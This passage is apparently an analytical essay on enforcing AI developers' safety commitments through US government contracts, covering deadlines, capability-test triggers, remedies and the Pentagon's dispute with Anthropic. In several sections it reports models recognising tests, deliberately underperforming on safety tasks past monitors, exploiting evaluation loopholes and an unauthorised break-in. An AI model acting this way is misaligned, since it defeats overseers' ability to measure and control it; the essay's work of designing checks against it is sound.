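Lapses are easier to see when a commitment has a date. Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late, and the three-month deadline needed no interpretation. If that deadline had been in a federal contract, a contracting officer could have proved the breach from the dates alone, but might reasonably have let such a minor delay pass. Serious breaches can be hard to prove.

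xAI missed a deadline by much longer. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised world leaders that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that a more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself under the Seoul commitments.

The dates are clear, but xAI could have argued that its February draft was a framework and therefore on time. If a contract sets a due date but no acceptance criterion, a developer may be tempted to deliver an empty document. The contract should list what the framework must contain and state that a section marked "to follow" counts as missing.

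In the August version, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. By Gallagher's account, xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Both sides could therefore agree on the score and still dispute whether xAI had broken its commitment, because they disagreed about which models it covered. Gallagher argues that a coding model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of escaping control. That is a good reason to include such models in the commitment, but it does not establish that the text included them.

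A drafter could have removed the exception by applying the limit to "every model the contractor releases, whatever its intended use". xAI would then have had to fix the model, withhold it or ask for a rule change before release.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That may reflect real improvement, but a score so close to a limit depends partly on chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, a result of 49% would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 52%.

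The Google dispute was about facts as well as wording. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

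A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

A threshold for "material", such as a rise of 10 percentage points on a named test, would have shown that the update needed evaluation. It would not have shown which model was running or whether Google had tested it before release. An outsider would have needed a record of model versions and dated test logs to establish that. The framework gave outsiders no right to see either, so they could not check Google's later statement, which may be true.

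### Which White House promises researchers could score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of AI companies' promises. It assessed all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments included testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models, sharing information and labeling AI-generated content.

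The commitments gave no clear criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. For each indicator, a company scored one if material it had published by the end of 2024 sufficiently demonstrated the action and zero otherwise, giving 480 scores across all companies. When scorers disagreed, the researchers wrote more specific criteria.

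OpenAI had the highest total, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and a careful company may keep the details of its security secret. Wang and colleagues therefore measured public evidence of performance, which can differ greatly from performance itself. The scores also depend on how well companies organize their websites, though the researchers supplemented their own reading with an automated search.

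Some indicators are much closer to contract deliverables than others. An outsider can usually find out whether a company rewards people who report flaws or has published its safety evaluations. A promise to limit access to model weights is also specific enough to check, but only with access to the company's records. Even with full access, reviewers would have to decide how much effort was enough to "empower trust and safety teams" or "protect children". The researchers scored all these promises yes or no, but the score for empowering a team depends far more on their judgment.

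The White House text also had a scope problem. For the seven companies that signed in July 2023, the commitments covered models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies joined that September, the wording changed to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company whose new model was slightly weaker than its previous one could have argued that none of its promises applied to it. Some signatories largely did not develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights was a poor fit for them.

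Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment fit the company's role in the supply chain and state its goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also want companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after making a commitment. In a procurement contract, an agency can also ask for evidence that isn't public. For the promise to limit access to weights, the developer could deliver a confidential quarterly list of everyone who had access, along with the access logs, and the agency's technical representative could check the list against the logs.

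## Whether capability triggers can be measured well enough for a contract

A precisely worded trigger is of little use if its test gives no clear answer. Testers can now often produce evidence that a model can help attack computer networks, and a developer would struggle to dismiss it. But Anthropic still could not tell after months of work whether its models had reached the capability threshold for biological weapons.

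### A clear result on network attacks

The clearest result so far comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. Zero Energy, its hardest range, has stronger security controls than earlier ones, and its designers did not plant a weak route for models to find.

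GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

A contracting officer could apply almost any sensible limit to the Astra results and get the same answer. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 74% to 100%. That interval accounts only for random variation between runs on this one network, and the model might do worse on another.

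Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute needed only four days in November to test OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An agency could fit a test like this between a model's completion and its delivery.

Sol's failure is harder to use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or more tokens, the units of text a model processes. Even if Sol had failed all 12 of 12 attempts, the upper end of the interval for its success rate would be about 26%, so it would not have passed the stricter rule in the worked trigger example, which set the limit at 20%.

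Sol was also one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July. If a contract had used only Zero Energy as its trigger, Sol would have counted as safe even after that attack. An easier range would have given an earlier warning. On the institute's older range, The Last Ones, Sol nearly completed the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. A drafter who wants a safety margin could therefore set the trigger at an average number of steps completed on a moderately hard range.

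Other hacking tests separate the same models less cleanly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with Sol on finding flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If a contract set the limit at 50%, Astra would be over it on the easy challenges and under it on the hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor predictor of how well a model will do. A drafter should run several existing models through a test before choosing the limit.

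### What the test conditions mean for a trigger

Three conditions of the Zero Energy exercise affect what its result can prove in a contract.

| Condition | What the result measures | What the trigger should state |
|---|---|---|
| The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | What someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its filters | Whether testers use the model with or without safeguards |
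| The network had automated controls but no security staff responding | Whether the model can find a way through, but not whether defenders would catch it | That success on the named range is enough |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login credentials | How well the model moves through a network once it has a foothold | The starting point, and what happens if the setup differs from the plan |

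The first condition suits a trigger for stronger safeguards, because the agency needs to know how much harm the safeguards must prevent. It would be a poor basis for claiming that the agency's own staff could use the model to hack. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections, but Thesis9 reports that approved security users can get a version with fewer refusals. An agency might be one of those users, so its contract should identify the version it will receive.

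The second condition gives the developer an argument if the drafter words the trigger loosely. Suppose the trigger is that a model "can compromise a well-defended network". The developer can reply that security staff would have noticed the attack, and Zero Energy provides no evidence against that. If the trigger is "3 or more successes in 12 runs on the range named in Attachment A", that reply is irrelevant. This wording includes a safety margin, so the agency will restrict some models that good defenders would have stopped.

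The setup error would cause the most trouble. If the contract said that the model starts outside the network, the developer could argue that the test was invalid, and on the text it would be right. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. An agency should do the same and add a rule for mistakes, such as this illustrative one:

> If a test departs from the plan in Attachment A, its result stands until a repeat test replaces it. The contractor may request a repeat within 5 business days. The government shall complete the repeat within 20 business days and shall pay the normal fee for the restricted model until the repeat is complete.

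The fee discourages careless testing, though it would not compensate a developer for damage to its reputation. The plan should also specify how to count unfinished runs. GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run did not change its result, but an interrupted run could determine whether the duty applies to a model near the limit.

### Biology results that settled nothing

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example was help with biological weapons. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

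Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had activated stronger protections in May 2025 and more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

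In a hacking test, the model can carry out the whole attack on a safe copy of a network, and testers can see whether it reached its target. No such test exists for biological weapons, so experts have to estimate how well knowledge tests or harmless laboratory work predict the ability to build one.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution before the question was settled, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The 2025 version of its policy already supported this, because it let Anthropic deploy a model only if the model was far enough from a threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If test results were uncertain, Anthropic therefore needed the safeguards to deploy the model.

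In Version 3.0, Anthropic went further and promised to maintain or improve those protections for weapons of known types, so it no longer has to prove that each new model is dangerous. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It concedes that it cannot say in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

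A drafter can copy the first part of this approach by making the biological safeguards a standing duty and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove them. An illustrative clause might read:

> The safeguards in Attachment M apply to every model the contractor supplies. The contractor may remove a safeguard only after the specialists named in Attachment N state in writing that the evidence rules out the model giving significant help with the biological harms in Attachment G. Their statement applies only to the model version they reviewed.

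The contracting officer only has to check whether the safeguards are on and whether a signed statement exists. The last sentence deals with slow trials. If a trial finds that last year's model gave significant help, that is a good reason to worry about its successors, but a finding of no danger is little evidence about this year's model.

Such a duty may never end, because it is very difficult to prove that a model cannot help. Harmless models will therefore carry filters that sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting trusted users from some filters, and an agency could ask for the same exemption for its own biologists.

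A contract could also define a trigger by comparison with a named model. Anthropic did this when it could no longer confidently rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. In a contract, "scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on at least three of the five tests in Attachment A" is much easier to check than "could automate research". However, the comparison doesn't establish whether the new model is dangerous, so it suits a duty to report better than a duty to suspend service.

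### Models that recognize a test

A successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have noticed the test and held back. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

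*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a November 2026 case in which the model performed below its ability on safety research tasks and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. These were not capability tests, but a model that holds back on research tasks could also hold back on capability tests, and the testers might not notice.

Testers can check whether a model holds back on safety tests by presenting similar tasks in two ways, once as a safety test and once as ordinary work, and comparing the scores. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20% on ordinary work and 10% on apparent safety tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 200 separate tasks for each version. That is practical for short coding problems but not for attacks that take 15 hours. The comparison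 would also not detect a model that held back equally in both versions.

The contract can at least make a low score harder to rely on:

> A result at or above the limit counts until a repeat test replaces it. A result below the limit counts only if the testers used at least the budget in Attachment A, tested the model without filters or refusal training, and completed the comparison in Attachment P. Otherwise, the government has no valid result.

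A missing result triggers the duty, so a suspicious low score would leave the restriction in place. High scores also need some checking, since a model may find the answers instead of solving the task. Testers should read the log of each success and discard any that came from a loophole. An agency should also treat serious cheating, like the July break-in, as an incident.

Even under these rules, testing won't establish whether a model would sabotage its users' work when it believed nobody was watching. In version 3.0, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep showing such risks are low, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing." A model could get a good result because it behaves well or because it recognized the test.

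### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

Testers can miss an ability even in a cooperative model. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In 2026, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it might have slightly underestimated the abilities of open-weight models because it had not tuned them for its tests, according to The Decoder.

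Small differences in the version tested can matter too. In April, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in six of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, so it had probably improved. But the scores alone do not prove this, because their exact 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 7% to 65% for three of 10 and 26% to 88% for six of 10.

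More runs would help, and they cost little compared with designing a test. The strict rule with a 20% limit needs at least 17 runs, which would cost about $2,900 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, although failed runs may use more computing. The contract should set the budget as a minimum and let the government spend more, because the amount that brings out one model's best performance may be too little for the next.

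A drafter also has to decide how many successful runs should set off the trigger. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying hardly needs a higher rate. On a live network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, and the AI Security Institute notes that its ranges have lacked penalties for setting off alerts. A trigger of "any success in 10 runs" is therefore cautious, and it makes most sense where an attacker could practice on a copy of the target.

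### Tests that models outgrow

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Within months, The Decoder reported that a newer version had cleared both of the institute's ranges. It also reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated the institute's test suite, so the tests could no longer measure how good the models were. The institute then took five months to build and secure Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time it was used.

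The institute's estimates of how fast models are improving explain why this happened. It measures the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Newer models then beat the faster projection. Even at 4.7 months, the length would roughly double while the institute built one range and grow almost sixfold during a one-year contract.

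An outgrown test can still activate a duty, since a model that solves it has plainly reached the limit. The trouble is that every new model will reach it, and officials who see the same alarm each time may start waiving it. Once that happens, the response should become a standing duty, like the biological safeguards, and the agency should use a harder test for the next level of protection. An illustrative clause might read:

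> When two models from different developers succeed in at least 90% of runs on a listed test, the response to that test applies to every later model without further testing. The government shall name a replacement test for any higher limit within 60 days. Until it does, the specialists named in Attachment N shall decide whether a model has reached that limit.

The government can meet the 60-day deadline only if it has already started building the replacement. It also cannot just apply the old limit to the replacement. Thesis9 reports that the institute regards Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder. Experts would have to choose a new limit, and the developer should be able to comment before it takes effect.

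### Developers who tune to a known test

Developers usually want high scores on public tests because they can advertise the scores. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. The model also found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating system targets without human help, so its ability was real, although a perfect score on public tasks could partly reflect familiarity with them.

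A contract trigger reverses the incentive, since the developer keeps its revenue only if the model scores below the limit. The developer could train the model to fail or refuse the listed tasks while leaving closely related skills intact. There is little public evidence that developers have done this. But an xAI model scored 49% on a public honesty test with a 50% limit, and a buyer who sees a score like that might wonder whether the model had improved or had only been trained to pass the test.

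The agency's best protection is a set of government tests that the developer has never seen. The developer can practice on published examples of the same kind, and the government uses different ones to decide whether the trigger has occurred. A range with no planted route is useful here because even its designers have no solution that could leak.

Secret tests create a fairness problem because a developer can't challenge a flawed question it has never read. According to Constantin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of Zero Energy. An agency could likewise have a second government body review its secret tests before awarding the contract. As with the jailbreak tests, the agency also needs new tasks for each important decision.

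### Which risks suit a number

Network hacking is the best candidate for a numerical trigger today, while the other main risks need different arrangements. Testers can run the real activity in a simulation, success is easy to recognize, and a government laboratory can finish the tests within days. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already acted on such a finding by requiring extra safety measures before it launched Astra.

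| Risk | Basis for the duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | Numerical trigger on a government test | The model can carry out the whole attack in a simulation |
| Help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Standing safeguards that only specialists can lift | Quick tests no longer rule the danger out, and trials are too slow |
| Help for experts with new kinds of weapons | Expert judgment | No safe test comes close to the real task |
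| Automation of AI research | Expert judgment, with reports on any model that clearly exceeds a named one | Someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Expert judgment, with fixed limits on the model's access | The model may behave well because it recognizes the test |

Expert judgment can still have a definite effect in a contract. The drafter can name the specialists, give them a single question and a deadline, and state what happens if they disagree. An illustrative clause might read:

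> Within 15 business days of receiving the contractor's evidence, each of the three specialists named in Attachment N shall state in writing whether the evidence rules out the harm described in Attachment G. The restriction ends only if all three state that the evidence rules out that harm.

The officer counts three signed answers and does not have to assess the science. But the result depends heavily on who the specialists are. Anthropic warns that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate. Cautious specialists may never agree that the evidence rules anything out, which would make the restriction permanent. Before awarding the contract, the agency should therefore ask the specialists what evidence would change their minds and attach their answers to the contract.

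## What a contracting officer can do once a duty is broken

A missing report may prove that a developer has broken its contract, but that alone does not penalize the developer. The contracting officer still has to choose a remedy. The standard remedies range from sending work back for correction to ending the contract and charging the developer for a replacement. They suit goods that arrive late or broken, so a drafter has to adapt them for a missed safety test.

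### From rejection to damages

The table lists the remedies roughly by severity. Most of the rules come from Parts 46 and 49 of the *FAR Overhaul* text. The entry on performance records draws on Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for lawyers who advise defense AI suppliers.

| Remedy | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Rejection and correction | The officer should reject work that falls short, and ordinarily lets the contractor correct it at its own cost if time allows |
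| Withheld or reduced payment | The officer must obtain a price reduction or other value when accepting work with a major or critical defect |
| Cure notice | The contractor gets at least 10 days to fix a failure other than lateness |
| Poor performance record | Officials assess the contractor at least once a year, and agencies use the assessments in later competitions |
| Suspension of use | The contract decides whether the agency can stop paying |
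| Termination for default | The officer may end all or part of the contract for late work, lack of progress or another broken term |
| Damages | The contractor owes the extra cost of a replacement and other measurable losses |

Under the standard clause for fixed-price supplies, the government may also charge the contractor for inspecting and testing rejected work again. An AI contract should include the same right, because each incomplete safeguard report a developer submits takes up specialists' time.

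Reducing the price is harder when the contract has a single monthly fee. The developer will argue that a missing report was worth almost nothing, since the model answered the agency's questions all month. For services, Part 46 suggests giving individual tasks their own values so that the officer can calculate a reduction. If the contract prices safety reporting at $50,000 of a $500,000 monthly fee, the parties don't have to argue about what the report was worth. The agency should set that share in the solicitation, because bidders could otherwise price safety work at a dollar.

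The officer can terminate for late delivery without advance notice, but for most other failures must first send a cure notice giving the contractor ten days to fix the problem. A safety report with its own due date is therefore easier to enforce than a general duty to "maintain safeguards". Ten days may be enough to restore a broken filter, but it is a long time to keep using a dangerous model, so the agency also needs a right to suspend use.

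The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a hosted model at any time, but the agency may have to keep paying. A safety clause should add that the fee stops when use is suspended.

A poor performance assessment can reduce a developer's future sales, but the effect depends on whether the next agency has another acceptable bidder. Assessments are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, so the public will not learn of a poor one.

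Before terminating for default, the officer must consider whether other companies can supply the service, how urgently the agency needs it, and how essential the contractor is to government programs. The officer can instead agree to a new schedule or let the contractor finish through another company. If the contractor later shows that it was not in default, the termination is treated as a termination for the government's convenience, and the government loses its claim to replacement costs.

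The government may recover no damages even after a proper termination. A replacement model might cost less, and a skipped test causes no measurable loss until something goes wrong. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, called liquidated damages, but the codified FAR requires that sum to be a reasonable forecast of the government's loss and does not allow it to be a penalty. The cost of having a government laboratory run the missing test would be a defensible basis for the sum.

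Under the standard disputes clause, as Trope explains, the contractor must keep working and comply with the contracting officer's decision while it appeals. Commercial customers seldom have this advantage. If the parties disagree about whether an update was a "release", the developer generally has to run the test first and seek compensation afterward.

### How an agency loses a right by not using it

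The Court of Claims held in *DeVito v. United States* (1969) that the government can give up its right to terminate a contract for lateness if it lets the contractor continue past the deadline and the contractor relies on that. Under Part 49 of the *FAR Overhaul*, if the agency seems to have waived a deadline, the contracting officer must set a new one in writing before terminating.

A quality requirement can lapse in a similar way. In *Gresham & Co. v. United States* (1972), the government had repeatedly accepted dishwashers without the automatic detergent dispensers that the specification required. The court held that a requirement lapses if the government knowingly ignores it for so long that the contractor reasonably believes it no longer applies.

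Suppose a developer delivers three quarterly safety reports a month late and the officer does not object. If the officer terminates the contract when the fourth is late, the developer will argue that both parties had stopped treating the dates as firm. The officer would defeat most of that argument by sending a short letter after each late report that sets a new date and reserves the government's rights.

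Acceptance creates another risk, because reviewers may discover an error months after they approve a report. A warranty can preserve the government's right to a correction for a stated period after acceptance. An illustrative one might read:

> The contractor warrants that each test result and log was complete and accurate when delivered. For 12 months after acceptance, the government may require the contractor to correct an error and repeat the affected test at no charge. Acceptance of a report does not limit this right.

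### Commercial purchases and other transactions

The overhauled Part 49 does not apply to commercial purchases, although officers may use it as guidance where it does not conflict with the commercial rules. Commercial contracts rely on clause 52.212-4, which the overhaul keeps with plain-language edits, according to DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-21*. The clause has separate provisions for ending a contract for convenience and for cause, as Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024) explains.

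In its codified form, the clause lets the government require the contractor to redo defective services, or seek a price reduction if redoing them would not help. It also permits termination for cause if the contractor breaks any term or fails to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when the government asks. An officer who hears that a developer has dismissed its safety testers could therefore demand assurances before a deadline passes. The codified Part 12 requires a cure notice before termination for anything except late delivery.

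The commercial clause limits damages more tightly. The contractor is not liable for consequential damages caused by defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. If an accepted model helps an attacker enter an agency's network, the agency may have to pay for most of the cleanup itself.

Contracting officers can adapt many commercial terms, but the codified rules require a waiver for terms that conflict with customary commercial practice. A fee deduction should be easy to defend as customary, because cloud suppliers commonly give customers credits for outages.

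An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract, often for a prototype, that falls outside the FAR. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of this kind in July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that these agreements are not subject to the Contract Disputes Act, the statute that normally governs claims between contractors and agencies. Dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies exist only if the parties negotiate them, so a drafter who uses such an agreement for a frontier model has to write out every remedy in the table and specify who decides disputes.

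### When a broken duty becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act adds a much heavier sanction if a contractor knowingly seeks federal money based on a material falsehood. The contractor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $29,000. The statute covers requests for money "whether under a contract or otherwise", so it can apply to other transaction agreements. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

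A contractor that breaches a duty is liable under the False Claims Act only if it also knew that its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed. A developer that thought a vague clause required a test, skipped the test and billed anyway could not avoid liability by later finding a more convenient reading. An honest misreading would be a good defense, but clear wording makes that defense less plausible.

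The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In the leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts mental health clinic billed Medicaid using codes for specific services and types of staff, although many of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent if leaving out a violation makes its specific statements misleading.

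The Court called the materiality standard "demanding". A requirement is not material merely because the government calls it a condition of payment or could refuse to pay over a violation. Courts also look at whether the violation was minor and what the government did in similar cases. If officials knew of a violation and still paid in full, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

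An invoice for "model access, June" contains very little that could be false. The Court left open whether a bare request for payment implies that the contractor has met every requirement. A drafter can avoid that question by having each invoice include the facts that matter:

> Each invoice shall state the model version supplied, the date and result of its latest test under Attachment A, and the delivery date of each document due in the billing period. The government relies on these statements to decide how much to pay.

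### What the word "material" adds

In its 2026 acquisition letter on unbiased AI, the Energy Department tries to establish materiality in advance by calling compliance material to award and payment. The pressure to comply extends beyond the company that signs because, as Tillipman points out, a prime contractor may face liability if its AI supplier's failure makes the contractor's own certification false.

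The label helps because it warns the contractor and a court can treat it as evidence of what the department considers important. But under *Escobar*, a contractor could still win by showing that officials routinely paid suppliers they knew were violating the clause. A court might also doubt a label that applies equally to a falsified test result and a misspelled name.

A safety contract should call only a few duties "material" and explain why each affects payment. For example, it could say that the agency will not pay for a model with no valid test result because it cannot tell whether the model is safe to use. The contracting officer then has to enforce those terms, because paying in full after a missed test weakens the government's position under the contract and may undermine a later fraud case.

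### Three settlements over scores and missing plans

Cybersecurity cases show that a false score or missing document can cost a contractor money even without proof that a hacker got in. Defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements and report a score, from −203 to 110, for how fully they have met it. The Justice Department announced all three settlements below in 2025.

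| Company | Amount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104, and a consultant later calculated −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | The government alleged that an internal system used for defense work had no security plan |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | The government alleged that a reported score of 98 did not describe any real system covered by the contracts |

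MORSECORP admitted the facts about its score. The consultant reported the lower figure in July 2022, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena. These dates gave the government evidence of what the company knew and when. The Raytheon and Georgia Tech settlements did not establish liability.

An AI developer could make the same mistakes with a capability test. It might report an old result after learning of a worse one, or test a version that the agency never uses. Either would be easier to prove if the contract required the developer to report the model version, the date and every result. Whistleblowers brought all three cybersecurity cases, and a developer's own testers would be just as well placed to notice a false report.

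Settlements are weaker evidence than judgments, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The government had also issued guidance on the defense security rules for years. A defendant could more easily argue that nobody considered a safety test important if a single agency had adopted it last month.

### Why agencies might not enforce clear terms

Officials may decide that they cannot risk punishing a developer they depend on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders relied so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that, if the company told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A developer knows that an agency this dependent on its model is unlikely to terminate the contract over a late report.

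Agencies also lack people who can judge the work. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman writes that acquisition teams generally don't have the expertise, test environments or access to threat information needed to assess an advanced model's hacking ability. Central testers can supply some of this. For example, CAISI agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out AI systems. Checking whether a required log arrived doesn't take such expertise, so the shortage is a stronger objection to duties of effort than to dated deliverables.

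Enforcement is hardest when the agency itself wants fewer safeguards. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of policy constraints that could limit lawful military applications. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A contracting officer under that instruction would have little reason to suspend a useful model over its developer's missed safety deadline.

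The False Claims Act cannot fully make up for an agency that is unwilling to enforce the contract. A whistleblower could still sue, but the defendant would point out that officials knew about the lapse and paid anyway. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss the case.

Tillipman's broader criticism is of "regulation by contract", in which the government makes AI policy through private bargains. These agreements bind only the parties and are made without the public debate a statute would get. OpenAI negotiated its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon in only a few days and, after a public backlash, announced amendments within days. The new text banned "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but that ban might not cover information about them collected as a by-product of another task.

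That criticism mostly concerns attempts to limit what the government does with AI. A safety duty limits the supplier, and Tillipman considers procurement "highly effective at conscripting the market" for that purpose. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the larger failure is that the government cannot secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI commercially. Clear deliverables could address part of that failure, but only if the agency is willing to ask for them.

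### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different statutes, in separate courts.

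On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. In September, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports.

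Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In DefenseScoop that month, Vincent (2026) reported that a group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

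The dispute weakens the claim that agencies are helpless against their suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about seven months after the designation. The Pentagon therefore did depend on Anthropic, but not permanently. A small civilian agency could find such a move much harder.

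The Pentagon's conduct toward Anthropic also shows that the government may use its bargaining power to remove restrictions. But those restrictions limited what the military could do with the model and had little to do with testing it for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want protection against theft. Its conduct is therefore only weak evidence that it would ignore a developer's failure to secure a model.

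In May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said in court that the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a less intrusive measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the government could simply have stopped doing business with the company. Writing smaller remedies into a contract gives officials quick options to try before the most drastic one.

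### A schedule of consequences

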